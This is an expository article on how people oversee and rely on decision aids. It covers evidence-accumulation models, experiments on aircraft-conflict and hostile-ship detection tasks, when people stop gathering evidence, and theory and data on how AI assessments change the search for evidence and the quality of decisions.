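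An accurate AI system gives researchers few errors to study. If it is right 90% of the time, a session of 100 decisions contains only 10 wrong assessments, and each one the overseer accepts raises the share of wrong assessments accepted by 10 percentage points. Strickland's team had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would come too close. For half of the decisions, they had an aid that was right 90% of the time, so each person saw 120 wrong assessments.

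They also compared each aided decision with an unaided decision on a matching pair of aircraft. Participants were right 89% of the time without advice, 94% when the advice was correct and 73% when it was wrong. So participants followed 27% of the wrong advice, but they would have made the same mistake in about 11% of these cases without advice. Only the remaining 16 points are an effect of the aid. Without the unaided comparison, researchers would count all 27 points as undue trust.

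Because nine in ten pieces of advice were correct, the aid raised overall accuracy from 89% to about 92%. But the experimenters paid participants by a different rule. A correct decision earned one point, wrongly rejecting advice or failing to answer lost one, and wrongly accepting advice lost nine. Always following the aid would have earned zero points over 600 decisions. The reported averages imply that participants earned about 373 points with the aid and would have earned about 415 by ignoring it and judging as they did unaided. The aid would have raised their scores only if the penalty for accepting wrong advice had been less than about 4.6 points. As with the two teams, whether the aid helped depends on how heavily someone chooses to penalize errors.

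### The speed-accuracy curve

People tend to make more errors when they decide faster, a relation known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. A speed-accuracy curve plots how accurate the same person or team is at different speeds.

The drone from the previous section shows why a single point on the curve is not enough. The overseer starts at even odds and stops when one kind of report leads the other by a set number. The second drone in this table is less reliable:

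| Lead the overseer demands | Drone right 90% of the time | Drone right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 1 look, 10% errors | 1 look, 20% errors |
| 2 reports | 2.4 looks, 1.2% errors | 2.9 looks, 5.9% errors |
| 3 reports | 3.7 looks, 0.14% errors | 4.8 looks, 1.5% errors |

Each drone has its own curve, and an overseer moves along it by demanding a larger or smaller lead. An overseer who has the poorer drone and stops at a lead of two is slower and makes fewer errors than one who has the better drone and stops at a lead of one. A study with only one point for each would correctly identify the slower overseer as more careful, but would not reveal that their evidence is worse.

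To draw the curve, researchers have to make the same people decide at several speeds, for example by changing the deadline or the pay. That takes more sessions, and the pressure can change how people work. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes a ship-classification task in which tighter deadlines led people to process evidence faster but less well. So points collected under different deadlines may belong to different curves.

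### Separating the evidence from the demand for it

Researchers use evidence-accumulation models to estimate both quantities from ordinary choices and response times. The models assume that evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold, which triggers the decision. The accumulation rate, or how fast evidence builds up, depends on the quality of the information and the person's attention to it. The threshold is how much evidence the person requires before deciding. A third quantity, non-decision time, is the time taken to see the display and press the key.

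In the simplest model, with two equally distant thresholds, accuracy P and average decision time T determine the rate and the threshold. If x is half the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), then:

rate = √(x × (2P − 1) / T)

threshold = x / rate

Team A has a rate of 0.21 and a threshold of 5.2, and team B has a rate of 0.20 and a threshold of 3.4. The two teams are almost equally good at extracting evidence, but A requires about 50% more of it before deciding. However, if five seconds of each team's response time went to reading and clicking, the rates would be 0.24 for A and 0.29 for B, making B the more skilled team. Because this non-decision time can change the conclusion, researchers estimate it from the full distribution of response times, not just the averages.

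Strickland's team used a model in which "conflict" and "no conflict" each have their own accumulator, and the first to reach its threshold determines the answer. Say the threshold is 10 units and the aircraft really are in conflict. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 4 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" at 2, so "conflict" wins after 2.5 seconds. (The rates vary at random from trial to trial, so the wrong answer sometimes wins.)

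Advice can affect this race by slowing the accumulator for the answer it opposes (inhibition) or by speeding up the accumulator for the answer it recommends (excitation). If wrong advice cuts the "conflict" rate from 4 to 3, it delays the right answer to 3.3 seconds and makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If it instead raises the "no conflict" rate from 2 to 5, the wrong answer wins after two seconds.

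Strong enough excitation can trigger a decision by itself, in which case the person may decide without really looking. With inhibition alone, the person still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach either threshold.

The 2021 experiment found mainly inhibition. Correct advice raised accuracy without speeding people up (2.08 seconds, compared with 2.03 unaided), while wrong advice slowed correct answers from 2.02 seconds to 2.48. Evidence thresholds barely changed, so having an aid did not lead people to demand less evidence. The pay rule may have encouraged this caution, since it penalized wrong acceptance heavily.

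Strickland, Loft and colleagues (2023) varied the aid's reliability in a follow-up, *Automated decision aids*. At 75% reliability, participants mostly treated the aid as an advisor. At 95%, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, which gave it more autonomous influence over the decision. Participants who did this more also reported more trust. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable. Relying more on a better aid is sensible, but it means that the aids most likely to replace a person's own check are those whose errors are rarest and hardest to study.

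Models of this kind can also correct misreadings of response times. Van Maanen and colleagues showed participants X-rays with advice about whether a bone was broken, labelled as coming from either an AI or people. Participants responded more slowly to the AI label, by 90 milliseconds in one experiment and 47 in another. In the model, the delay came mainly from a higher threshold, meaning that participants took in evidence at the same rate but needed slightly more of it before responding. In the first experiment they still agreed with the AI as often as with people, so they were more cautious but no more likely to reject the advice. The effect was small, and in the second experiment the estimates for separate conditions were much less certain.

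These models need hundreds of decisions per person, and they usually assume one continuous build-up of evidence. Boag and colleagues report good fits for tasks in which decisions took 2 to 10 seconds on average. Team A's 20 seconds are outside that range, and the assumption of a continuous build-up does not hold for a doctor who orders a test and returns two hours later.

### What to compare a team with

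A score means little without something to compare it with. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed the measures in use and found no agreed set of benchmark metrics for human-machine teams. Four useful comparisons are the human alone, the AI alone, the best possible combination of the two, and the best possible stopping point.

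To show whether the human and the AI each help, a study has to compare the team with each of them working alone. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, 113 adults judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue, alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. The aid improved their accuracy, but the comparison with the aid alone shows that they would have reached 93% by always following its recommendation.

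The best possible combination tells the researcher how much a team could have gained. If the person's errors and the aid's are independent, the highest sensitivity the two can reach is:

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

The aid's sensitivity was 3. For a person with a sensitivity of 2, close to the average participant, the best possible team reaches 3.6 and is right about 96% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants with this optimum and with six cruder rules, some of which appear here:

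| Rule for combining person and aid | Sensitivity for a person at 2 and an aid at 3 | Participants' average sensitivity against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh both sources' evidence by how good each is | 3.6 | 1.00 below |
| Use the aid's verdict to shift one's own criterion by the ideal amount | 3.3 | 0.69 below |
| Always follow the better of the two | 3.0 | 0.29 below |
| Follow the aid 93% of the time, oneself otherwise | 2.9 | 0.11 below |
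| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 2.4 | 0.27 above |

Participants did about as well as someone who follows the aid in a randomly chosen 93% of cases, but their pattern of answers shows they were not doing this. One explanation that fits is that they shifted their criterion towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as they should have.

Two of the three experiments also tested stated confidence by having the aid show a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants could have used this number to decide when to defer to the aid and when to rely on their own eyes, but they gained no more from the aid than participants who saw only "orange" or "blue". Those who saw the number knew that a higher one meant the aid was more likely to be correct, but not how much more likely.

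The formula for the best combination requires both sensitivities and assumes independent errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a more general method, which calculates how much a perfectly rational decision-maker could still gain from the information available to people. They applied it to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were fakes, before and after seeing an AI prediction. Of all the clues, a flickering face had the most unused value for unaided people and the least for the AI. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people use some of that value, but much of it remained unused. Guo and colleagues note that most analyses measure how well the human, the AI and the team perform, but not how well they could have performed with the available information.

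The best stopping point minimises the total loss from errors and delay, given how fast the person takes in evidence. To find it, a study has to set the loss from errors and from delay and estimate that rate, so studies leave it out even more readily. Bartlett and McCarley let people look at each image for as long as they liked and did not analyse time. Under the pay rule in the 2021 aircraft experiment, participants lost nothing by taking longer within the eight seconds allowed, so they should have used as much of that time as helped them. They answered after about two seconds, perhaps because they valued finishing the session.

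Suppose an error cancels out four correct decisions. Team A then scores 1.5 a minute and team B scores zero. Under the simple model, the best threshold for B's own accumulation rate would give 92% accuracy at about 25 seconds per case and a score of about 1.5. A's best score would be much the same, so A already stops at nearly the right point. B's whole shortfall comes from deciding too early, and B could improve by taking longer over each case as well as by using a more accurate AI.

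## Experiments in which people choose when to stop gathering evidence

Researchers who study people and automation often conclude that operators decide too early. Much of the evidence comes from the ship task, which Patton, Wickens, Clegg and their colleagues have used in experiments since 2021. In each version, participants decide when they have seen enough to name the hostile ship, within a limit of 35 moves. The experimenters treat the number of moves as a measure of how much evidence a person needs before deciding.

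### The ship task without an aid

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements*, varied how erratically the ships moved and gave participants no help. Accuracy was between 50% and 60%, compared with about 8% for guessing. Participants generally stopped before the 20th move, and those who made more moves tended to be more accurate. The experimenters concluded that people fail to gather enough information, and later papers in the series draw the same conclusion.

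Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, tested whether people look longer when there is more to look at. Each of 35 participants did 12 trials with three other ships, 12 with six and 12 with nine. They averaged 15.3, 17.5 and 19.8 moves respectively, and were right 53% of the time overall. Tripling the number of other ships raised the number of moves by less than a third, and the experimenters suggest participants may have been overconfident about coping with a crowded display.

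In the same experiment, participants' accuracy above chance (their score minus what a guess would earn) did not differ significantly between the three displays. This would happen if people added roughly as many moves as the harder displays required. The participants were responding to difficulty in the right direction, but the result doesn't show that they stopped at the best point on any of the displays.

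The extra moves are probably not the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment found a different result with almost as large an increase in moves as in 2024. In Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2022), *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, participants made 14 moves with three ships and 16 with six, but their accuracy fell from 58% to 47%. The drop remained significant after the experimenters allowed for chance.

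The same paper tested a memory aid. On half of the trials, every ship left a trail showing its previous nine positions, so participants did not have to remember them. In the first of two experiments, accuracy rose from 57% without trails to 66% with them. Participants learned more from each move when they had trails, but they made about as many moves before stopping (15.8 without trails and 15.5 with them).

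These results also suggest why stopping early may do less harm than it seems to. To spot a shadower, a participant has to compare the recent moves of several ships with their own. If they can hold only the last few moves in mind, each new one pushes out an old one, and after a while further moves add little. Patton and colleagues suggest that three ships may already overload memory, so that participants could not accumulate more evidence. If that is right, telling people to make more moves would help less than giving them trails.

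The average also doesn't show how much trials differ. A distant hunter needs only slight changes of heading to come closer, so it looks much like a ship on its way somewhere else. Across the series, accuracy on hunters fell steeply as their starting distance increased, while accuracy on shadowers barely changed. A good stopping rule would therefore allow more moves for some trials than for others. The 2022 and 2024 papers report the number of moves by number of ships but not by distance, so it is unclear whether participants did this.

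### The same task with an aid

In the 2023 experiment, which introduced the yellow highlight, Patton and colleagues had participants do eight trials alone, 16 with the aid, and two more alone. The aid raised accuracy by about 25%, to 75%, well below the aid's own 87%. Participants made an average of 15.85 moves with the aid and 20.01 without it. Patton and colleagues conclude that the aid let people reach correct decisions sooner.

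Part of the gap between 75% and 87% comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if both the ship and its behaviour were right, while the aid highlighted only a ship. When participants chose the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so they must have picked the right ship in about 81% of the aided trials, about six points below the aid's 87%.

Participants may have made fewer moves with the aid because they sped up as the session went on, since all the aided trials came after the first unaided ones. The last two trials, which had no aid, partly test this. If the aid alone had shortened the search, the number of moves should have returned to about 20, but it was about 17, so most of the reduction remained without the aid. Habit, practice or a wish to finish could all explain that.

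Accuracy on those last two trials was lower than on the first eight. Patton and colleagues had hoped that the aid would free participants to learn the task, but they conclude that the memory load left them no capacity to learn. Participants also made fewer moves than at the start, which could explain some of the decline. With two trials each, participants could score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

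Half of the participants saw a line of text with a count of suspicious moves, which gave them almost all the information they needed to apply a stopping rule. They read it at least once, spending 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. They also trusted the aid more than participants who did not see the text (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale). But they did not stop at a significantly different point (16.5 moves with the text and 15.1 without), and they were no more accurate.

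The text may have described what participants could already see, since they usually recognised the behaviour once the highlight drew their attention to a ship. Reading the text also competed with remembering the tracks.

### What a move costs the participant

A participant stopped too early if the benefit of another move would have outweighed its drawbacks. In the 2022, 2023 and 2024 papers, the experimenters describe no bonus for a correct answer and no penalty for a slow one, or for a hunting ship reaching the participant's own. Going by these descriptions, extra moves have no drawback, and a participant who cares only about accuracy should use all 35.

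But each move takes time, and the participants are members of the public taking part through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete studies. In the first 2022 experiment, they made about 16 moves per trial at two seconds each, and the session lasted about 45 minutes. Using all 35 moves on each of the 36 trials would have added about 23 minutes. That would have cut the hourly earnings of someone on a flat fee by about a third, with no extra pay for their answers. For that person, stopping at 16 moves may be sensible.

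In 2023 the experimenters excluded the most obvious cases, two people who had made fewer than seven moves per trial and scored below chance. That left in people who made a moderate effort, who are likely to be much more common.

Experimenters can reduce the time that participants save by stopping early. *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions* (van de Wouw, McKay and Furl, 2024) studied a different kind of stopping, in which people saw up to 12 prices for a phone contract one at a time and could not go back to a price they had rejected. In some versions, anyone who accepted a price early had to click through a grey square for each price they had not seen, so choosing early saved much less time. In some versions, the experimenters also paid a bonus of up to 12 pence for choosing one of the best three prices. A ship experiment with both features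 would be a much fairer test of whether people stop too early.

The aid's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how much extra moves would have helped in the 2023 experiment. The aid was 87% accurate when participants stopped after about 16 moves, and about 94% accurate after 24 moves in the simulations. Someone who always followed the highlight could therefore gain about seven percentage points by making eight more moves, which takes about 16 seconds. On average, each additional correct identification would take just under four minutes of extra looking. If a wrong identification does more harm than four minutes of delay, people who stopped at 16 moves stopped too early.

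Measured by correct identifications per minute, however, 16 moves was the better choice. Following the highlight at that point gives about 1.6, compared with about 1.2 after 24 moves. The estimate is rough because the simulated participants steered in simple patterns, and part of the gap between 87% and 94% may come from how real people steered. If so, waiting would add less than seven percentage points, and the break-even delay would be longer than four minutes.

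### Do more moves make people more accurate?

The other main support for early stopping is that people who made more moves were more often right. The strength of this relation varied a lot across the series. It was 0.40 in the 2021 study, and the later experiments gave these values:

| Experiment | People analysed | Average moves | Correlation between moves and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patton and colleagues, 2022, six ships | 33 | 15.7 | 0.21 |
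| Patton and colleagues, 2022, three or six ships | 33 | 15.0 | 0.12 |
| Patton and colleagues, 2023, without the aid | 126 | 20.0 | 0.33 |
| Patton and colleagues, 2023, with the aid | 126 | 15.9 | 0.37 |
| Patton and colleagues, 2024, three, six or nine ships | 35 | 17.5 | 0.57 |

The small samples could explain much of this variation. With 33 people, an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value between about −0.2 and 0.45. With 35 people, an observed correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.75. All the values are positive, so the relation is probably real, but differences between people could produce it even if making more moves did not help anyone.

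Suppose half of the participants are conscientious. They make 22 moves and are right 65% of the time because they watch the screen closely. The other half are distracted, make 12 moves, and are right 45% of the time. The correlation between moves and accuracy would be strong even if nobody in either group would have gained anything from one more move.

Comparing a person's long trials with their short ones doesn't show how much each move helps, because people look longer when a trial is hard. Someone might stop after 10 moves when a hunter is obviously closing in and after 25 when all the ships look alike. Their long trials would then contain more errors than their short ones, even though every move had helped. To measure how much a move helps, the experimenter has to set the number of moves, for instance by ending trials at random points and asking for an answer.

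Gathering more evidence can be a mistake even when it makes people more accurate. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, D'Ambrogio, Grohn and colleagues (2026) had 20 people choose which of two patches of 100 dots contained more red ones. Covers hid the dots' colours. When a participant pointed at a patch, a first batch of colours appeared after two seconds and the rest followed one by one, every 150 milliseconds, until the participant looked away or chose. Participants did this in four fixed 25-minute sessions, so time spent on one pair of patches left less time for later pairs.

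Participants who gathered more evidence were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.74, higher than in any of the ship experiments. But some of them gathered more than the best policy that D'Ambrogio and colleagues calculated, and although their accuracy was generally higher, they tended to earn fewer points because they completed fewer trials. If the researchers had looked only at accuracy, as the ship experiments do, they could have concluded that everyone should have looked longer. (Their best policy depends on assumptions about what sampling costs the participant, so it isn't beyond dispute either.)

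The ship task has a fixed number of trials, so a slow participant loses time but no trials. This design may not affect people's behavior much. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, found that people did at least as well with a fixed number of trials as with a fixed time. They also point out that the best strategy depends on a person's goals and resources. Caution is best for someone who wants to be accurate and has plenty of time, while a faster, less accurate strategy may be best for someone else.

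### Where people stop too late

People also stop too early in many other tasks, which is consistent with a general human tendency. Van de Wouw and colleagues note that people often look at fewer options before choosing than an ideal decision-maker would. In their experiments, people were also reluctant to look at more prices when a change in the task made that the better strategy. After ruling out several other explanations, they concluded that many participants were too pessimistic about the prices still to come. People in the ship task might stop early for a similar reason if they expect little from the next ship movement. However, they are trying to identify a fixed fact and lose nothing by passing up an option.

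Other experiments find the opposite. According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (2018), people who make many quick perceptual judgements mostly earn less per unit of time than they could, because they are too cautious. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* describes early work in which participants watched a light go on and off to infer a hidden probability, and gathered more observations than they needed. The same review describes a card-sampling task in which people gathered too few.

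Some of the same researchers, including Clegg, reported the result that is hardest to reconcile with the early-stopping account. In *Paying a price for information*, Wickens, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked people to search for a downed aircraft and offered them a more powerful sensor at a price. When the price equalled the expected gain, so that buying and not buying were equally good, participants bought the sensor 65% of the time. When the price far exceeded the gain, they still bought it half the time, though they should never have done so.

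One explanation that would fit both sets of results is that people respond too weakly to the cost of evidence, so they gather too little when the cost is low and too much when it is high. *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment* (2022) found this pattern in a single experiment. Its healthy participants took fewer samples as the cost per sample rose, but they still took too many when the cost was high and too few when it was low. People who were worried about their memory, the study's main focus, took more samples than the healthy participants throughout, which brought them to about the right number when the cost was low.

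On this reading, people stopped early in the ship experiments because the experimenters set no explicit penalty for moves. The same people might look too long if each move brought a hunter closer and they were penalized for being caught. This is only a conjecture, since no one in the series has run the ship task with different penalties. It also fits poorly with the results on quick judgements, where caution loses more time but the penalty for each extra moment is small.

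*To Use or Not to Use* reports an online experiment in which 508 people decided whether to use a generative AI tool. The researchers varied how long the tool took to respond and compared participants' decisions with the best strategy. Depending on the delay, participants gave up on a useful tool too early or waited too long for it. Their decisions differed from the best strategy in similar ways when the researchers varied how often the tool made mistakes.

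### Training people to gather more evidence

If operators stop too early, showing them what they would gain by looking longer might help. Patton and colleagues tried this in the 2025 study with a machine-learning aid. Participants first had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid, so they experienced doing the task well. They could then choose how much evidence to gather and whether to switch the aid on.

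Once participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they performed better than on the trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly experiencing good strategies can improve people's later decisions. In *Research*, a summary of his laboratory's work, Clegg adds that requiring people to gather more evidence while the aid is running can make them more likely to use it.

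The improvement over unaided trials doesn't by itself show that the enforced looking helped, because an aid can raise accuracy without any special training, as the highlight did in 2023. The useful comparison is with people who had the same aid and freedom but didn't have to gather extra evidence.

In one experiment in Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), 50 people did 16 ship trials alone and 16 with a machine-learning aid, then chose whether to use the aid on each of eight more trials. The aid marked a ship in yellow if it was at least 50% confident that the ship was hostile, and in red if it was at least 75% confident. By the end of a trial, it had marked the hostile ship 74% of the time, sometimes along with others. Participants switched the aid on in 67% of the trials where they had the choice. They were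 right in 47% of the trials with the aid on and 19% of those with it off. This difference probably overstates the aid's effect, because participants chose when to use it. When the experimenter chose, accuracy was 43% with the aid and 26% without.

Participants' reluctance to spend time probably doesn't explain all of these figures. Switching the aid on took one click and could hardly have made a trial much longer, yet participants left it off a third of the time. Some never used it although they were doing badly without it. The aid was off by default and participants had to decide by the sixth move, so inertia may explain some of this. The choice also seems to depend on how much people trust the aid relative to their own ability. Participants who trusted the aid more tended to use it more often, though this relation was weak and fell just short of significance in that experiment.

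Participants did use the aid more when the task was harder, however. In another experiment in the dissertation, with 86 people, they used it in 45% of trials with two other ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. This adjustment was in a sensible direction, as it was in 2024, when participants made more moves if there were more ships.

The drop in evidence after training in the 2025 study also has two possible explanations. Participants may not have learned how much the extra moves helped, or they may have learned it and decided that the gain wasn't worth the time. In the second case, the training worked, but participants weighed the gain against the time differently than the experimenters did. Paying participants for accuracy and charging them for moves would help distinguish these explanations, because those who understood the gain would look longer when accuracy paid more.

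*Of monkeys and men* (2015) reports studies in which some participants, at least while a task was new to them, gathered more evidence before deciding than would have maximized their earnings. Training beginners to look longer could make that error worse.

A navy that wanted to use such training would first have to decide how long its crews should look, and a fixed number of moves would be a poor target. A crew that learned always to make 25 moves would do well against a shadower that keeps its distance. But if a hunter started nearby, the extra moves would let it come closer, even though participants found close hunters easiest to recognise.

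## How an AI assessment changes the search for further evidence

In the ship task, participants made fewer moves with an aid than without one. Searching less is sensible, because the aid has already provided part of the answer. The effect of a shorter search on the final decision is less obvious. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) studied an overseer who reasons perfectly in *Does AI Help or Harm?* and found that an accurate AI assessment can still make that person's decisions worse.

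In the model, the overseer starts with a probability for each possible state of the world. The overseer knows how often the AI system gives each assessment in each state, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities when the assessment arrives. The overseer then decides how much further evidence to gather, pays for it, and acts.

The cost of evidence depends on how much uncertainty it removes. In most of their examples, Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, which is zero when the overseer is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The overseer can acquire anything from a weak hint to a full answer, and chooses whatever makes the net gain largest. Net gain is decision quality, the average payoff of the final action, minus the cost of the evidence.

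### A doctor who stops testing

One of their examples concerns a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The treatment helps severe cases a lot and low-risk cases a little, and it harms patients with a third condition that rules it out. Not treating has a payoff of zero. The AI system reports only whether the patient is a severe case, and it is always right. For every 1,000 patients, the doctor's best policy is:

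| Patient's state | Patients | Payoff from treating each | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | +1 | 133 | 0 |
| Treatment harmful | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | +3 | 86 | 100 |

Without the AI, the doctor does some testing, which identifies most of the severe cases and nearly half of the low-risk ones. Decision quality is 0.364 per patient, the tests cost 0.244, and the net gain is 0.120. With the AI, the doctor treats the 100 severe patients and sends everyone else home untested. Decision quality falls to 0.300, but with no test costs the net gain rises to 0.300.

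The doctor has a good reason to stop testing once the AI has ruled out a severe case. The patient then has a one-in-three chance of being low-risk and a two-in-three chance of being harmed by treatment. A test that settled the question would add 0.33 per patient on average, because it would find the third who gain 1 each, but it would cost 0.64. Weaker, cheaper tests would also cost more than they add.

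Before the AI, the same tests could identify both severe and low-risk patients, and the chance of finding a severe one justified most of the expense. The AI removes that reason for testing. The severe patients do better and nobody gets a harmful treatment, but the low-risk patients lose more than the other two groups gain.

### Who pays for the search

The doctor in this example does the extra work, and the hospital and its patients bear the consequences of the decision. Chen and colleagues judge the AI by decision quality because, they argue, effort is often private and hard for outsiders to observe. The AI does harm by that measure, since it lowers decision quality by 17.6%, but it more than doubles the value of the work by the doctor's own measure.

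Which measure is right depends on how much the hospital should care about the doctor's effort. The AI lowers quality by 0.064 and saves 0.244 of effort, so it is an improvement overall if the hospital gives effort more than about 26% of the weight it has for the doctor, and a mistake if it gives less. A hospital with exhausted staff might well give it more, because the time saved on one patient goes to another.

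It also matters whether the burden of gathering evidence is really effort. When an overseer on a warship spends a minute on another look, the main loss may be the minute, which the whole crew loses. In that case everyone should use net gain as the measure, and the conflict largely disappears. Chen and colleagues prove that an AI assessment never lowers net gain when the burden of gathering evidence is calculated from entropy. Under another rule for calculating it, they construct a treatment example in which decision quality falls by 22.5% and net gain by 21.1%. This is possible only because, under that rule, the same test can become more burdensome once the assessment has changed the doctor's beliefs.

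The hospital in the original example would have trouble noticing the loss, because its records would show more severe patients treated and no harmful treatments. Nobody tested the patients who lost out, so nothing in their files marks them as missed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of AI systems log follow-up tests, record reviews and searches as well as final decisions.

### Why two possible states are safer

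The doctor's problem has three possible states. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two, no AI assessment can lower decision quality, whatever the available actions and payoffs. This extends a result in *Human and Machine* (2024), by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, for a person choosing between two equally important labels.

In the warship example, the contact is either hostile or harmless, so the probability that it is hostile describes what the overseer believes. Suppose that, given the burden of gathering evidence, it is best to keep looking until that probability reaches 0.95 or falls to 0.20. With the losses used earlier (100 for a false alarm and 25 for a miss), the expected loss from errors is 5 at either threshold. An AI assessment that moves the overseer from 0.70 to 0.50 or 0.90 changes how much looking remains, but the search still ends at 0.95 or 0.20, with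 the same expected loss of 5. If the assessment moves the probability past a threshold, say to 0.99, the search ends at once with a smaller expected loss.

With three possible states, the overseer may no longer be able to reach some of the beliefs at which they would have stopped gathering evidence before seeing the AI's assessment. For example, the belief that a patient was probably either low-risk or severe used to justify treatment, so the doctor treated many low-risk patients. After the AI has ruled out a severe case, further testing cannot lead the doctor back to that belief.

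The proof assumes that the overseer updates by Bayes' rule and knows how reliable the assessment is. It guarantees nothing for an overseer who believes a stated reliability of 0.97 when the true rate is 0.70, even with two states. The proof also assumes that evidence can be gathered in any quantity, however small, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. Much real checking comes in fixed amounts, such as a blood test or a drone flight, and the guarantee can then fail even with two states.

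Suppose that a drone look takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5, and there is time for only one. At a probability of 0.70, the overseer sends the drone, and the expected loss from errors is then 4.75. If a calibrated AI assessment arrives first, it raises the probability to 0.95 in half of the cases and lowers it to 0.45 in the other half. Both figures lie outside the range in which a look is worth the effort (0.46 to 0.92), so the overseer never sends the drone. The expected loss from errors is then 5 at 0.95 and 11.25 at 0.45, or about 8.1 on average. This is less than the total of 9.75 without the AI (4.75 from errors plus 5 for the look), so the overseer is better off, but the expected loss from errors is about 70% higher.

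### When a better assessment makes things worse

Making a crude AI assessment more precise eventually removes the harm it does, but a small improvement may not be enough. Suppose the AI in the treatment example names the patient's exact state in some share of cases and otherwise reports only whether the case is severe. If it always named the state, decision quality would be 0.600. It has to name the state in about 21% of cases for decision quality to return to 0.364, the level the doctor achieved alone. Below that share, the doctor makes worse decisions than without the AI, despite having more information.

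Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Whenever a harmful assessment exists, there is a way to make the AI steadily more informative, starting from no information, that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. In one of their numerical examples, decision quality is 5.36 without an AI, falls to 4.42, and then rises to 5.72. A hospital that finds an early version of a system made decisions worse therefore can't infer much about a later version, and a good result with a crude system doesn't guarantee a better one with its successor.

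Making an assessment easier to understand can also reduce the search for evidence and make decisions worse. In an extension of the model, the overseer has to spend effort on interpreting the AI's output. If this takes enough effort, the overseer ignores the output and gathers evidence as before. If it takes little, the overseer reads the output and then gathers less evidence. In one example, decision quality is 3.71 when the overseer ignores the AI and 3.47 when interpretation takes no effort. It is 3.45 at one intermediate level of effort, where the overseer learns less from the AI but still gathers less evidence than without it.

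The last of their examples shows a different harm, in which the overseer keeps searching but for the wrong things. A triage nurse, say, sorts cases into four categories. Three are serious, and correctly sorting a case into one of them is worth 30. The fourth is routine and worth 5, but it accounts for 62% of cases. Evidence is very hard to get, so without an AI the nurse puts every case into one of the serious categories and tries to pick the right one. The AI marks four in five cases as more likely than average to be routine, and the nurse files most of those as routine.

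Decision quality falls only from 4.59 to 4.57, but the example's figures imply a large shift in which cases the nurse sorts correctly. The nurse now sorts 77% of routine cases correctly instead of none, but only 19% of serious cases instead of 40%. Accuracy, counting every case equally, rises from 15% to 55%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would call the system a great success, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each category.

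This kind of harm requires quite specific conditions. They prove that it cannot happen when all categories matter equally, or when there are only three categories. The second result doesn't apply to the treatment example because the doctor there has two actions for three states, and treating is right for two of them, so it isn't a sorting problem.

### Fact-checkers who search less and still overrule the AI

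The theory describes perfect reasoners, but there is also good evidence on people who reason imperfectly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), about 1,500 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true and a link to a Google search on its subject. They could look things up for as long as they liked. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

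Participants searched less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 0.5. The statements the AI was confident about were presumably easier, since people working without its probability also did better on them, and this probably explains part of the gap.

A second experiment separates the two effects by randomly varying whether participants saw the AI's probability for each statement or only the overall share of true statements. Seeing the probability for each statement shortened the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and reduced the share of statements for which people consulted an outside source from 69% to 63%. People saved about seven seconds when the AI's probability was above 0.75, but only about one second when it was between 0.25 and 0.75. So a confident AI assessment shortens the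 search, but by much less than 40%.

This shorter search did little harm on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that showing people the AI's probability lowered the chance that their own evidence alone pointed to the right answer by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. The drop was 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false. Seeing the probability raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

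That result fits the theorem about two states, since a statement is either true or false. Chen and colleagues show that whether an assessment can do harm depends on one curve, which plots the overseer's final decision quality against their starting belief. If the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never runs below it, no calibrated assessment can lower decision quality on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a similar curve from behaviour, plotting people's accuracy against the probability the AI gave them. It was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. Their participants were far from perfect reasoners, so this is better evidence than the theorem alone could give, though only for this task.

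When the AI's assessment was confident and calibrated, participants searched too much and put too much weight on what they found. They would have been more accurate if they had simply followed the AI when it put the probability below 0.33 or above 0.69. A calibrated probability close to 100% leaves almost nothing to find out, yet participants still spent about 60% as long on statements with such a probability as on the most uncertain ones, and sometimes overruled the AI afterwards.

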